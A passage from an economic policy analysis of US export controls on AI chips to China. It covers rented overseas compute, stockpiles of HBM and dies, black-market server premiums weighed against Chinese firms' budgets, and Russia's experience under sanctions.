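Rented chips suit training better than most smuggled ones because the data centre has already connected them into a large cluster and Nvidia can service them. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie thinks Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

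Estimates of how much compute Chinese firms rent vary widely. Sigrid Wang of the advisory firm Hutong Research told Kok and colleagues that foreign data centres supply about 30 percent of the compute available to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 1 million H100e, or 37 percent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure counts all the compute that was for rent, whether or not Chinese companies rented it. King calculated it by taking the 20 million H100e sold worldwide and subtracting chips that nobody rents out, chips sold to China and chips that US laboratories use. The lower figure comes from press reports of actual rentals, and she thinks the truth is probably close to it.

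The new rule's effect depends more on how much growth it prevents than on how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad now. Before the rule, IFP projected that the compute they could access abroad would grow from about 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule only stops that growth, China will be 1.8 million H100e short of the projection by the end of 2027, which is twice Huawei's output this year. Comparing China's rentals just before and after the rule would miss most of this loss.

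### What the November 2026 rule covers

The rule restricts renting indirectly, by requiring suppliers to get a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold for a data centre is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores nearly 16,000 and a B300 about 54,000, so a data centre crosses the threshold with about 760 H100s or 220 B300s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

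Morrison Foerster points out two provisions that make the rule harder to avoid. Facilities that share their work over a network count as one data centre, and the licence requirement also applies if an operator starts serving Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

The first of these provisions makes the rule stricter on training than on inference. Suppose a developer rented 750 H100s, just under the threshold, at each of 100 separate sites. Its 75,000 H100s would be enough to serve many users. But to use them all for one training run, the developer would have to link the sites, and the rule would then treat them as one data centre far above the threshold.

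Several things remain legal:

- Rentals below the threshold need no licence.
- Systems that recommend products or posts for online shops and social media are exempt, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. A foreign inspector would struggle to confirm that a cluster for ByteDance only ranks videos.
- Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Operators that continue without one face "future export restrictions", a threat that works best on operators who want to buy more American chips.
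- Data centres inside the United States may fall outside the rule. Stan describes it as covering data centres anywhere, whereas Kok and colleagues say it applies outside the United States. Chips that an American company sells to another inside the country don't obviously involve an export.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. This makes it harder to get chips into Southeast Asia under a false customer name. Governments there, unlike Beijing, have reasons to cooperate. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. The US Commerce Department has also threatened penalties for countries that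 tolerate evasion. Malaysia has advised data centres not to serve seven companies on US blacklists, including Megaspeed (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026).

The rule put chips meant for Chinese customers on the resale market and also held up new projects. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for chips that would have served ByteDance in Malaysia, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. These reports mostly concern new capacity and don't show how many Chinese customers have lost chips they were already using. Many may not have lost any yet because of the 90-day period.

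If Chinese companies do lose rented chips, other companies will probably use them instead. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese developers had 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2025 and everyone else had about 17.2 million, a ratio of 6 to 1. If all the rented chips had gone to other customers, the ratio would have been 10 to 1. If the same number of chips had been destroyed, it would have been only about 9.6 to 1. Seized smuggled chips may sit unused in a warehouse, which would have the same effect on the ratio as destroying them. Ending a rental therefore improves the leader's relative position slightly more than seizing the same amount of hardware.

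### Older chips and gaming cards

Developers who can't buy or rent new Nvidia chips can buy older or smaller ones. The mid-2026 black-market prices suggest that many did. The table divides those prices by each product's arithmetic performance, assuming that the A100 server holds eight chips.

| Product | Late 2025 or early 2026 (yuan per H100e) | Mid-2026 (yuan per H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 server | 79,000 | up to 238,000 |
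| RTX 6000 Pro workstation card | 99,000 | up to 257,000 |
| B300 server | 147,000 | 293,000 |

Per unit of compute, an A100 once cost about half as much as a B300, which makes sense for a chip from 2020 that uses roughly three times as much electricity for the same work. By mid-2026 it cost about four fifths as much, so the cheap substitutes were running out as well. Some of these prices are the highest sellers asked, so the gap may have narrowed less than they suggest.

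What an old chip can replace depends on the job:

| Substitute | Large training runs | Small experiments | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Yes, at higher cost | Yes | Yes |
| A100 | Possible, but needs far more chips | Yes | Smaller models |
| H20 | Poor, because of weak arithmetic | Some | Good, because of fast memory |
| Ascend 910C and 950DT | Difficult with current software | Some | Yes |
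| Ascend 950PR and RTX 6000 Pro | Poor | Small models | Mainly prefill |
| Gaming cards | No | Small models | Small models |

The H200 is the strongest of these substitutes. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones, but they would need more chips, buildings and electricity, and would pay roughly 50 percent more. A rich company can afford that, so for a developer with access to enough H200s, a ban on Blackwell chips works almost like a tax.

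Gaming cards are much less useful for frontier work. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, has plenty of arithmetic power for its price but only 24 gigabytes of memory and no fast direct link to neighbouring cards. A model with a trillion parameters takes up at least 500 gigabytes even when heavily compressed, so it would have to be spread over more than 20 cards that exchange data slowly. The card works well for testing ideas on small models. Weak chips help at the frontier mainly because a rival can use them for small experiments and keep its best chips for training.

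### Whether controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

Critics argue that a ban creates the competitor it is meant to prevent. Without Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers get customers they could not have won on quality, and the revenue pays for better chips. Those customers also find faults in the chipmakers' software. Epoch AI describes how this could work for Huawei, whose CANN software would improve if the best Chinese laboratories had to use it every day. In 2025, Chinese makers held about 41 percent of the country's market for accelerator servers. Wang puts Nvidia's share that year at 55 percent, all of which Chinese makers could hope to win if Nvidia left.

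Defenders of the controls reply that China wanted its own chips anyway. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. Huawei released the first version of CANN in 2018, four years before the October 2022 controls. Defenders also argue that controls on HBM and chipmaking machines limit Chinese output regardless of demand. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000.

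That estimate supports the controls on memory and equipment. It doesn't show whether banning Nvidia's chips helps Huawei, because the US could keep those controls and still sell finished chips to China.

Market share can't settle the question either. If Nvidia sells two million chips in China and local makers sell one million, the local share is 33 percent. If a ban then halves Nvidia's sales, the local share rises to 50 percent even if local makers sell no more chips than before. The 41 percent figure would support the critics only if Chinese makers had produced more because Nvidia sold less.

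Investment data are better evidence for the critics. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. The timing fits the critics' argument. But the US government had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020 under separate rules, so the company would have had a reason to build its own factories even if Nvidia had remained free to sell in China.

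Chinese chipmakers, however, have order backlogs of more than a year, which suggests that supply, not demand, limits their output. Pushing more buyers towards Huawei would then mainly lengthen the queue. Beijing's requests in trade talks also suggest a supply limit. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked Washington to loosen the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or lithography tools.

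Beijing's response to looser controls may be the most informative evidence on whether American bans drive its push for self-sufficiency. When Washington allowed H200 sales, Beijing held up most of the shipments and told companies to use Chinese chips. If the bans were the main reason for the push, partly relaxing them should have weakened it. Critics can answer that Beijing had already learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers, and that the damage is permanent. They may be right, but then selling chips now would not undo it.

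The sizes of the two effects also favour the defenders for the next few years. Even if Huawei's entire 2026 output of 880,000 H100e existed only because of the controls, it would replace less than half of the 1.8 million H100e that the remote-access rule may deny Chinese firms by the end of 2027. The ban has probably sped up work on CANN and the use of slower memory, which mostly helps with serving users.

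The critics' case gets stronger towards 2030, when Chinese factories may have enough memory for demand to affect chip output again. Today's high prices and full order books would then have paid for some of that capacity. Beijing could provide an earlier test by letting in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Huawei still sold every chip it could make, Nvidia's sales would not have reduced Huawei's output, so the ban could not have been raising it.

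## Allowing for stockpiles

More than a third of the compute in Huawei's 2026 chips depends on foreign memory that Chinese companies already had when the year began. They had bought most of it by 31 December 2024, when the United States fully restricted sales of such memory to China. An analyst who judged the restrictions by Huawei's output since then would mostly be measuring earlier purchases.

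### Why buyers stock up

Buying chips early insures a company against the higher prices a ban could bring. If the company sees an even chance that a ban will raise a chip's price by 80 percent, buying now saves it an average of 40 percent of today's price. This is worthwhile if holding the chip costs less than that, and holding costs very little if the company can use the chip immediately. Sellers also hurry to sell before a ban closes the market to them.

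The rush to stockpile distorts before-and-after comparisons. Suppose a country uses 100 units of some part a month, all imported, and expects a rule that will cut imports to 40. For six months before the rule it imports 160 a month, so it has 360 in store when the rule starts. Its companies keep using 100 a month for another six months, and the rule seems to have no effect. Import data exaggerate the effect, because imports fall from 160 to 40, or by 75 percent, while the lasting loss is 60 percent. When the stock runs out, use drops to 40 almost at once, and observers can easily attribute the drop to a more recent rule or arrest.

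### Months of cover

A simple rule estimates how long a stock postpones a shortage:

months of cover = stock ÷ monthly shortfall

The shortfall is what companies need each month minus what they still get from other sources, such as smuggling and domestic factories. In the example, the shortfall is 60 units a month, so a stockpile of 360 units lasts six months.

The rule assumes a constant shortfall, but the need for AI compute keeps growing. Take a stock that would last 24 months at constant need, with nothing else coming in. If need doubles every year at a steady rate, then after *T* months companies will have used up

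(12 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/12) − 1)

months' worth of the original need. Setting this equal to 24 gives 2^(T/12) = 2.39, so *T* is about 15 months. The first year uses up 17.3 months' worth. The remaining 6.7 last only three more months, because need has more than doubled by then.

Ageing further shortens the time a stockpile lasts. If stored goods lose some of their usefulness, companies have to use more of them to do the same work, which has the same effect as faster growth in demand.

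| Case | Months the stock lasts |
|---|---|
| Need stays constant | 24 |
| Need doubles every year | 15 |
| Need doubles, and stored goods lose a fifth of their usefulness each year | 13.5 |
| Need doubles, and stored goods lose half their usefulness each year | 11.5 |
| Need doubles, and a fixed supply from elsewhere covers half of the initial need | 18.5 |
| Need doubles, and the stock is twice as large | 23 |

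Doubling the stock makes it last only eight months longer. A fixed outside supply adds even less, about three and a half months, although it would have doubled the cover to 48 months if need had stayed constant. If companies need 100 units a month and get 50 from elsewhere, the shortfall is 50. A year later they need 200 and still get 50, so the shortfall has tripled to 150 although need has only doubled. Domestic production makes a stock last much longer only if production grows too, and if it grows fast enough, the stock may never run out.

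The rule works for parts that a factory uses up, such as memory. Installed AI chips keep working until they fail, so they have no comparable run-out date, but they meet a smaller share of a developer's needs as those needs grow. If need doubles every year, chips that meet all of a developer's needs today will meet half of them in a year and a quarter in two.

### Nvidia chips bought before each rule

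Chinese companies bought about 198,000 A100s in the two years before the October 2022 rule, ChinaTalk estimates. That was mostly ordinary demand. For a year after the rule, they could legally buy the A800 and H800, which were nearly as good. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports, citing former officials, that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It closed the gap only in October 2023. Large-scale smuggling seems to have started after that, since buyers had little reason to smuggle while the legal chips were good enough.

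Buyers expected the second rule. In August 2023 Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, $4 billion of them for delivery in 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's tech giants order $5bn in Nvidia chips*. The US government announced the rule in mid-October, with the limits to take effect in 30 days, and Nvidia tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders before then. About a week later the government made the limits effective immediately (Fortune, 2023), which probably kept billions of dollars' worth of chips out of China.

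Estimates of how many A800s and H800s arrived differ by a factor of three. ChinaTalk counts about 237,000, while CSIS gives 790,000 in *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly the year the chips arrived were a little over $9 billion, including chips that have little to do with AI. The August orders imply a price of about $10,000 for an A800, so 790,000 chips would have cost about $7.9 billion if all were A800s, and more if many were H800s. The lower count fits Nvidia's sales better, unless Nvidia billed many of the chips to customers in other countries.

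The H20 rush is the best-documented case of stockpiling. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began preparing for a ban in 2024. KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips* reports that in early 2025 they asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, ideally by the end of May. The orders were worth over $12 billion, and Nvidia delivered several billion dollars' worth before the April rule stopped shipments.

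Stockpiling H20s gave Chinese companies less extra time than the headline figures suggest. Epoch AI puts H20 sales in spring 2025 at $4.6 billion, which at $12,000 each is about 380,000 chips. If those sales cover three months, normal use would have taken 250,000 of them, leaving about six weeks of extra supply. The companies may have built up more in 2024. Even six weeks' supply would have lasted into May 2025, when Chinese distributors were selling smuggled B200 servers at about the usual premium. H20 stocks may partly explain why that premium didn't rise, so the steady premium is weaker evidence that smugglers could easily bring in more chips.

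Beijing also worries about stockpiling. In January 2026 it asked some companies to pause their H200 orders so that they wouldn't rush to stock up before it decided on its import policy, according to a report carried by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong are also a stockpile, but only Beijing can release them.

### Huawei's dies and memory

A logic die is the piece of silicon that does a chip's arithmetic. Huawei's 910C contains two, packaged with memory. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei used a shell company to get more than 2 million dies from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues put the number at 2.9 million. Since about a quarter of 910Cs fail during packaging, these dies would be enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million working chips.

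In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to run out by mid-2026 and SMIC to have enough capacity by then to replace them. If they were right about SMIC, the stock lasted just long enough that losing TSMC did little to reduce the number of Ascend chips. Losing TSMC still left Huawei with weaker chips, because SMIC can't match TSMC's newer processes.

The memory stock was larger, and China has had more trouble replacing it. In August 2024, Bloomberg reported that the US planned to restrict HBM. The US government announced the rule on 2 December and required full compliance from 31 December. By then, Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung, which was struggling to sell its HBM to Western chip companies. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in the four weeks between the announcement and the deadline. CSIS argues that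 the leak and the delay gave up the advantage of surprise.

A 910C needs eight of these stacks. If a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, 7 million stacks are enough for 700,000 working chips, or about 550,000 H100e. Those four weeks may have given China almost as much compute as all the chips smuggled in through 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 660,000 H100e.

The months-of-cover rule gives a rough date for when the memory ran out. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, leaving 2.8 million. Smuggling probably added another 1.5 million, so Huawei would have started 2026 with about 4.3 million. If the earlier production took about 14 months, Huawei was using 540,000 stacks a month, and its remaining stock would have lasted eight months, until about the end of August 2026. Epoch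 AI also models the stock as running out during 2026. It inferred the smuggled amount from unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and calls that estimate speculative.

Reports from the autumn fit that timing. By September Huawei had raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to over 250,000 yuan, according to *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026). In November *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reported that Huawei had asked some customers to find memory for its next flagship chip themselves. The 950DT uses newer memory than the stockpile held, so these reports don't show directly that the stock is gone. But if Huawei can no longer build 910Cs from old memory, it has to rely more on newer memory. Chinese factories can't yet supply it, because none produces HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants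 have a record year* (Downing, 2026).

### Chipmaking equipment

China has also stockpiled the machines that make chips. Its imports of this equipment reached $4.3 billion in October 2023, nearly 80 percent more than a year earlier, as Cao reported in the South China Morning Post. In the first seven months of 2024 they rose 44 percent to $25.9 billion, according to Mobile World Live's *China chipmaking equipment imports soar*. The five largest toolmakers earned $38 billion in China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to figures the House Select Committee on the CCP collected from them for *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Some of that money paid for servicing, and some of the equipment makes ordinary chips.

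Differences between countries' rules gave China much of the time it needed to stockpile. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match a US rule six months later or not at all. Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment, and Japanese toolmakers charge extra for fast delivery.

Industry sources told CSIS that the Chinese chipmakers SiEn and Pensun bought more chipmaking equipment than they needed to supply their customers and put some of it into storage unused. They could buy it legally because the rules restricted sales to certain companies rather than to the whole country, and both said they would make only older types of chip. In early 2025, SMIC finished buying the equipment it needed from them and from a Huawei factory. It had been making about 20,000 advanced wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut dies) a month and aimed to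 reach 50,000 by the end of the year. A count of the equipment that SMIC itself had imported would not have shown this increase.

### What keeps its value in storage

| Good | Value after two years in storage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Nearly all of it | Needs servicing and parts from the manufacturer |
| Logic dies | Most of it, while Chinese factories can't make much better ones | Ageing design |
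| Memory | Most of it, or more if memory becomes scarce | Old stacks may not fit new chips |
| Finished AI chips | Falls quickly | New chips do far more work for the same electricity |

Old equipment can keep making the same chips for years, but the House committee points out that factories depend on toolmakers for maintenance. Stopping that maintenance is one of the few ways to reduce the value of a stockpile after a rival has bought it.

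Stockpiled parts are useful only as long as a chip can use them. The version of the 950DT that Huawei is expected to ship this year needs a 24-gigabyte stack in each memory position. Samsung's old stacks mostly hold 16 gigabytes, so Huawei could use them only to make more 910Cs.

Finished chips become outdated fastest because competitors move on to better ones. By ChinaTalk's count, the A100s, A800s and H800s that China legally bought before the October 2023 rule total about 217,000 H100e. That was only 8 percent of the compute China could use at the end of 2025, and Nvidia now sells as much in three or four days. Old chips can still matter to individual developers. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, said in 2025 that many large Chinese models still relied on previously bought H100s and H800s for training. A shortage can also raise the price of old chips without improving their performance,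 as it did for A100 servers in 2026.

### When to measure the effect

Patel and colleagues put Huawei's output at about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, a rise of almost 60 percent in the first year after the HBM control. Signs of a serious shortage appeared in autumn 2026, so someone evaluating the control at the end of 2025 could have called it a failure. If buyers can stock up before a rule takes effect, results from its first year or two generally understate its eventual effect on supply.

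Supporters of a control can misuse this argument by explaining away any disappointing result on the grounds that the stock hasn't run out yet. They should say when they expect it to run out and what they expect to happen then. Patel and colleagues did this for Huawei's memory. They expected a shortage by the end of 2025, which was some months too early by Epoch AI's figures. They also expected output to drop in 2026, but it didn't, because Huawei used slower memory. The expected shortage may also never come if stocks last until domestic production takes over, as the TSMC dies may have done.

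A short delay in enforcement can let a rival stockpile enough memory to last much longer than the delay. If Huawei got 80 percent of the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024, those four weeks gave it about ten months of memory at its 2025 rate of use, or roughly two and a half months for each week of notice before the deadline.

Developers can't stockpile rented compute as they can chips and memory. The most they can do is run their big training jobs before the remote-access rule's grace period ends in mid-February 2027. If regulators enforce the rule, its effect should show up sooner than the effects of the controls on chips and memory did.

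## Asking whether a state can pay

A Chinese developer that runs out of stockpiled chips has to buy more at black-market prices. The claim that Beijing and its richest companies would simply pay the premium is easy to check against their budgets.

### The bill for 100,000 chips

Take a cluster of 100,000 B300s. The leading US training runs of around 2025 used about as many chips, though a B300 has more than three times the arithmetic performance of an H100. The cluster needs 12,500 eight-chip servers, which cost $6.9 billion at the US price of $550,000. Buying them in China adds

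extra bill = number of servers × (price in China − price in the US)

In April 2026 a server cost about $1 million in China, so the extra cost was $450,000 each for 12,500 servers, or about $5.6 billion. By November sellers wanted at least $2.8 million per server, which raises the extra cost to about $28 billion and the total to $35 billion.

Alibaba's capital spending (what it pays for equipment and buildings) was 50.5 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion, in July to September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent together spent 131.9 billion yuan, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), so Tencent spent about $12.1 billion. ByteDance, a private company, made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, and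 is reportedly arranging a $29.6 billion loan, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The third phase of China's national chip fund started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan. The US cloud companies Amazon and Alphabet told investors at the start of 2026 that they would together spend about $380 billion this year.

| Source of money | Amount | April bill as a share | November bill as a share |
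|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's capital spending, one quarter | $7.5 billion | 75% | 370% |
| Tencent's capital spending, one quarter | $12.1 billion | 46% | 230% |
| ByteDance's net profit, half a year | $20 billion | 28% | 140% |
| ByteDance's bank loan | $29.6 billion | 19% | 95% |
| National chip fund, third phase | about $51 billion | 11% | 55% |
| Amazon and Alphabet, planned capital spending for 2026 | about $380 billion | 1.5% | 7% |

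Any of the three Chinese companies could have paid April's bill. November's bill equals more than four months of Alibaba's and Tencent's combined capital spending, which also has to cover buildings, ordinary servers and Chinese chips. But $28 billion is only about 0.15 percent of China's annual output of roughly $19 trillion, so the government could pay for the cluster if it wanted it badly enough.

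The control also reduces how many chips a Chinese buyer gets per dollar. An American company could get about 509,000 B300s for the $35 billion that a Chinese buyer would pay for 100,000.

### Why the real bill would be higher

The calculation assumes that a buyer can get 12,500 servers at the price quoted for one. An order that size would push the price up. Suppose smugglers deliver 12,500 servers a year at $2.8 million each, and the state wants another 12,500 for one laboratory without taking any from other Chinese buyers. Smugglers would then have to double their deliveries, and how much the price must rise depends on the elasticity of supply.

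| Supply elasticity | Price per server | Extra bill for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | $2.8 million | $28 billion |
| 2 | $4.0 million | $43 billion |
| 1 | $5.6 million | $63 billion |
| 0.5 | $11.2 million | $133 billion |
| 0 | No price is high enough | The servers don't exist |

Everyone else who buys a server that year pays the higher price too. Some would drop out, leaving more servers for the laboratory, but then China as a whole would gain fewer than 12,500.

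The cost also recurs, because a developer that wants to keep up has to buy the next generation of chips, and a bigger cluster of them. If the cluster's value doubles every year and the percentage premium stays the same, the extra cost doubles too.

The bill could be smaller for two reasons. Many of the November quotes were asking prices, and some sellers might have settled for less. The scarcity rent that a laboratory pays to a reseller in Shenzhen also stays in China, where the government can tax it, so Beijing loses only the money that goes to foreign suppliers, smugglers and lost shipments. These corrections could lower the bill by billions, but they wouldn't increase the number of servers China gets.

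### Telling a budget limit from a quantity limit

A buyer faces a budget limit if more money would get it more chips, and a quantity limit if more money would only raise the price. This distinction follows from the earlier one between enforcement cost and scarcity rent, but testing it doesn't require knowing smugglers' costs.

The test needs an event that gives buyers more money without making smuggling easier or harder, such as a subsidy, a loan or a share issue. An analyst then looks at what buyers spent, how many chips they got and what each one cost. Suppose buyers spend 40 percent more. The budget was the limit if they get 40 percent more chips at the old price, and the number of chips available was the limit if they get the same number at a 40 percent higher price. Most real cases will fall in between, and the share of the extra money that went into more chips rather than higher prices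 shows how much additional money would help.

Alibaba's share sale in August 2026 offers an approximate test of whether money was its only constraint. The company raised 80 billion Hong Kong dollars, about $10 billion, to spend on AI. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that in November its chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors it might lower its long-term targets for computing capacity and its total investment plan because governments were changing their policies on compute. Wu also expected cloud revenue to grow by 30 to 45 percent next year, down from 53 percent in the latest quarter, and cited the new export rules and uncertain supply. If Alibaba had lacked only money, it would have raised its targets after getting $10 billion.

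But Alibaba is also under financial pressure. Its free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus 34.5 billion yuan in the quarter, and an executive facing worried investors has a reason to blame foreign rules for a smaller plan. Wu still expects investment to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028. The announcement is therefore fairly good evidence of a quantity limit, though money may have played a part.

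The market for smuggled servers provides clearer evidence. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* (2026) follows a broker who flew to Shenzhen in August to find B300s for a buyer. At a hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying, the broker found 40 or 50 people, all middlemen. After two months of searching, the broker had closed no deals, and the asking price had risen above 17 million yuan. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had joined the trade, and so many of the offers were fraudulent that even a buyer with unlimited cash couldn't pay safely.

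Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026). One would expect this from buyers who have money but can't get the product they prefer, but pressure from Beijing could produce the same result. Beijing was already applying this pressure in May, when ByteDance raised its 2026 capital spending plan by at least 25 percent and gave Chinese chips a larger share, according to Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026).

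A year earlier the test would probably have given the opposite result. The premium on a B300 server was about 14 percent and smuggling was growing, so a developer with more money could probably have bought more chips. Arguments based on 2025 evidence that Beijing can pay its way around the controls may have been correct at the time but no longer hold.

### Who pays

Start-ups reach their budget limit first. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, recently began raising $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). If it spent everything on B300 servers, it would get about 14,000 chips at the November price, or almost 73,000 at the US price.

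Large companies pay out of profits and borrowing. ByteDance's net profit margin fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2024 and about 16.7 percent in the first half of 2026, mainly because of its AI spending. It still earned $20 billion in those six months, so it has room to spend more. But a company also has to expect a return. 方 reported that President Trump has said Washington might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two to three years, once a newer generation is out. If that happened, a company that had paid five times the US price would have to compete with rivals that paid the ordinary price, long before its rental income had covered the cost.

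A state doesn't need a commercial return, so it could pay where companies won't. So far, Chinese subsidies mostly support other things. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips, but not Nvidia's. Even if smuggled servers qualified, halving the bill for a B300 server would save less than $5,000 a year, compared with a premium of about $2.25 million. A server that draws 14 kilowatts all year uses about 61,000 yuan of electricity at half a yuan per kilowatt-hour.

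Cities also give start-ups vouchers for renting compute, which the same newspaper valued at $140,000 to $280,000 each in 2024. The larger amount is a tenth of the November price of a B300 server.

Beijing's strongest tool is its power to decide who uses the chips already in the country, which costs it almost nothing. It could order several companies to pool their best chips for one training run. The cluster of 100,000 B300s equals about 340,000 H100e, or 19 percent of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates were inside China at the end of 2025. Someone would have to move and reconnect the hardware, much of it of different types, and the companies that gave up chips would have less compute for their own research and customers.

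Paying the premium also takes money China could spend on its own industry. The November bill equals more than half the capital of the chip fund's third phase. Chipmaking equipment also keeps its value far longer than servers do, so a government that wants to catch up permanently has good reason not to pay the premium, even if it can.

### Russia after 2022

Russia's imports since it invaded Ukraine are the best recent evidence for the claim that a determined state absorbs the cost of export controls. The United States, the EU, Japan and others restricted about 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, including processors, bearings and machine tools.

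Researchers disagree about how much Russia still gets. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, compared imports in 2021 and 2023 and found that other countries had fully replaced the lost supply for 73 percent of these strategic products. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a report from the Kyiv School of Economics, found that the value of the imports fell by more than half for an extended period. Both findings can be true because the first counts products, so a cheap bearing counts as much as an expensive processor. Simola (2026), in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia*, a review by a Bank of Finland economist, also concludes that Russia hasn't fully replaced most of what it lost.

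Nearly all the studies agree that Russia pays more, but they measure different things:

- Emlinger and Lefebvre estimate that the price of strategic products rose by 122 percent. They attribute most of the general rise in Russia's import prices to suppliers' higher profit margins.
- Simola reports that Chinese prices for sanctioned goods rose by 40 to 60 percent more than for other products.
- BOFIT researchers cited by Fortune (2025) found that the median price of sanctioned goods from China rose by 87 percent between 2021 and 2024.
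- Risinger and Hilgenstock put the premium over what China's other customers pay at around 300 percent in 2025, meaning four times the price. But Russia's premium over world prices, counting all its suppliers, was below 50 percent for most of the war.

Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that their premium estimates depend heavily on method, and in 2021 Russia was already paying China more than other customers did. It is reasonable to say that prices doubled for Chinese goods, but that would overstate the increase for Russia's imports as a whole.

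Ball bearings allow a rough version of the budget test. Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*. The price per bearing therefore doubled. The test is rough because the controls tightened over the same period.

Weapons output nevertheless grew. Production of the Kh-101 cruise missile rose from 56 a year to about 50 a month despite component shortages, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Increases Kh-101 Missile Production Despite Component Shortages*. Ukrinform's *Russia can launch up to 100 ballistic missiles at Ukraine per month* (2026) reports that Ukrainian intelligence expects Russia to deliver up to 700 missiles for its Iskander system in 2026, the same as in 2025. Missile Matters' *How Many Ballistic Missiles Is Russia Producing?*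 treats that figure as an upper bound and suggests that monthly output may vary with the supply of foreign components.

Missile counts leave out some of the costs of the effort. Connolly (2026), in *Red Star Rising*, emphasises that Russia's arms industry depends on ageing Soviet stockpiles and foreign parts. Simola puts state support for the economy at 12 to 13 percent of GDP between 2022 and 2025, and describes falling revenue and profits at companies that rely on imported inputs, especially in science and technology. The state protected missile production partly at the expense of civilian companies.

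Russia can pay easily because a missile needs few chips. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains 100 controlled chips at $20 each. If the chip price quadruples, the missile costs $6,000 more, or 0.6 percent. For 700 missiles a year, Russia would need 70,000 chips, which would cost $5.6 million at the higher price and fit in a small van. Economists have known since Alfred Marshall that demand for an input tends to be inelastic when the input makes up a small share of the final cost.

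An AI cluster is nearly the opposite, because chips and the servers that house them make up most of its cost. The 12,500 servers would weigh well over a thousand tonnes. A developer also has to get them within months, because a training run can't start with a tenth of the cluster, while a missile factory can assemble missiles one at a time as parts arrive.

Russia could also turn to China, a huge manufacturer that makes many of the same goods and has not joined the controls. Apart from China itself, no country outside the controls makes AI chips comparable to Nvidia's. Russia has struggled too where quality matters. It tried to replace American chips in its missiles with Russian ones in 2025 and went back to American chips in 2026, according to Ukrainian sources cited by h.ua's *Росія повернулася до американських мікрочипів для ракет* (2026).

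### Soviet computing under CoCom

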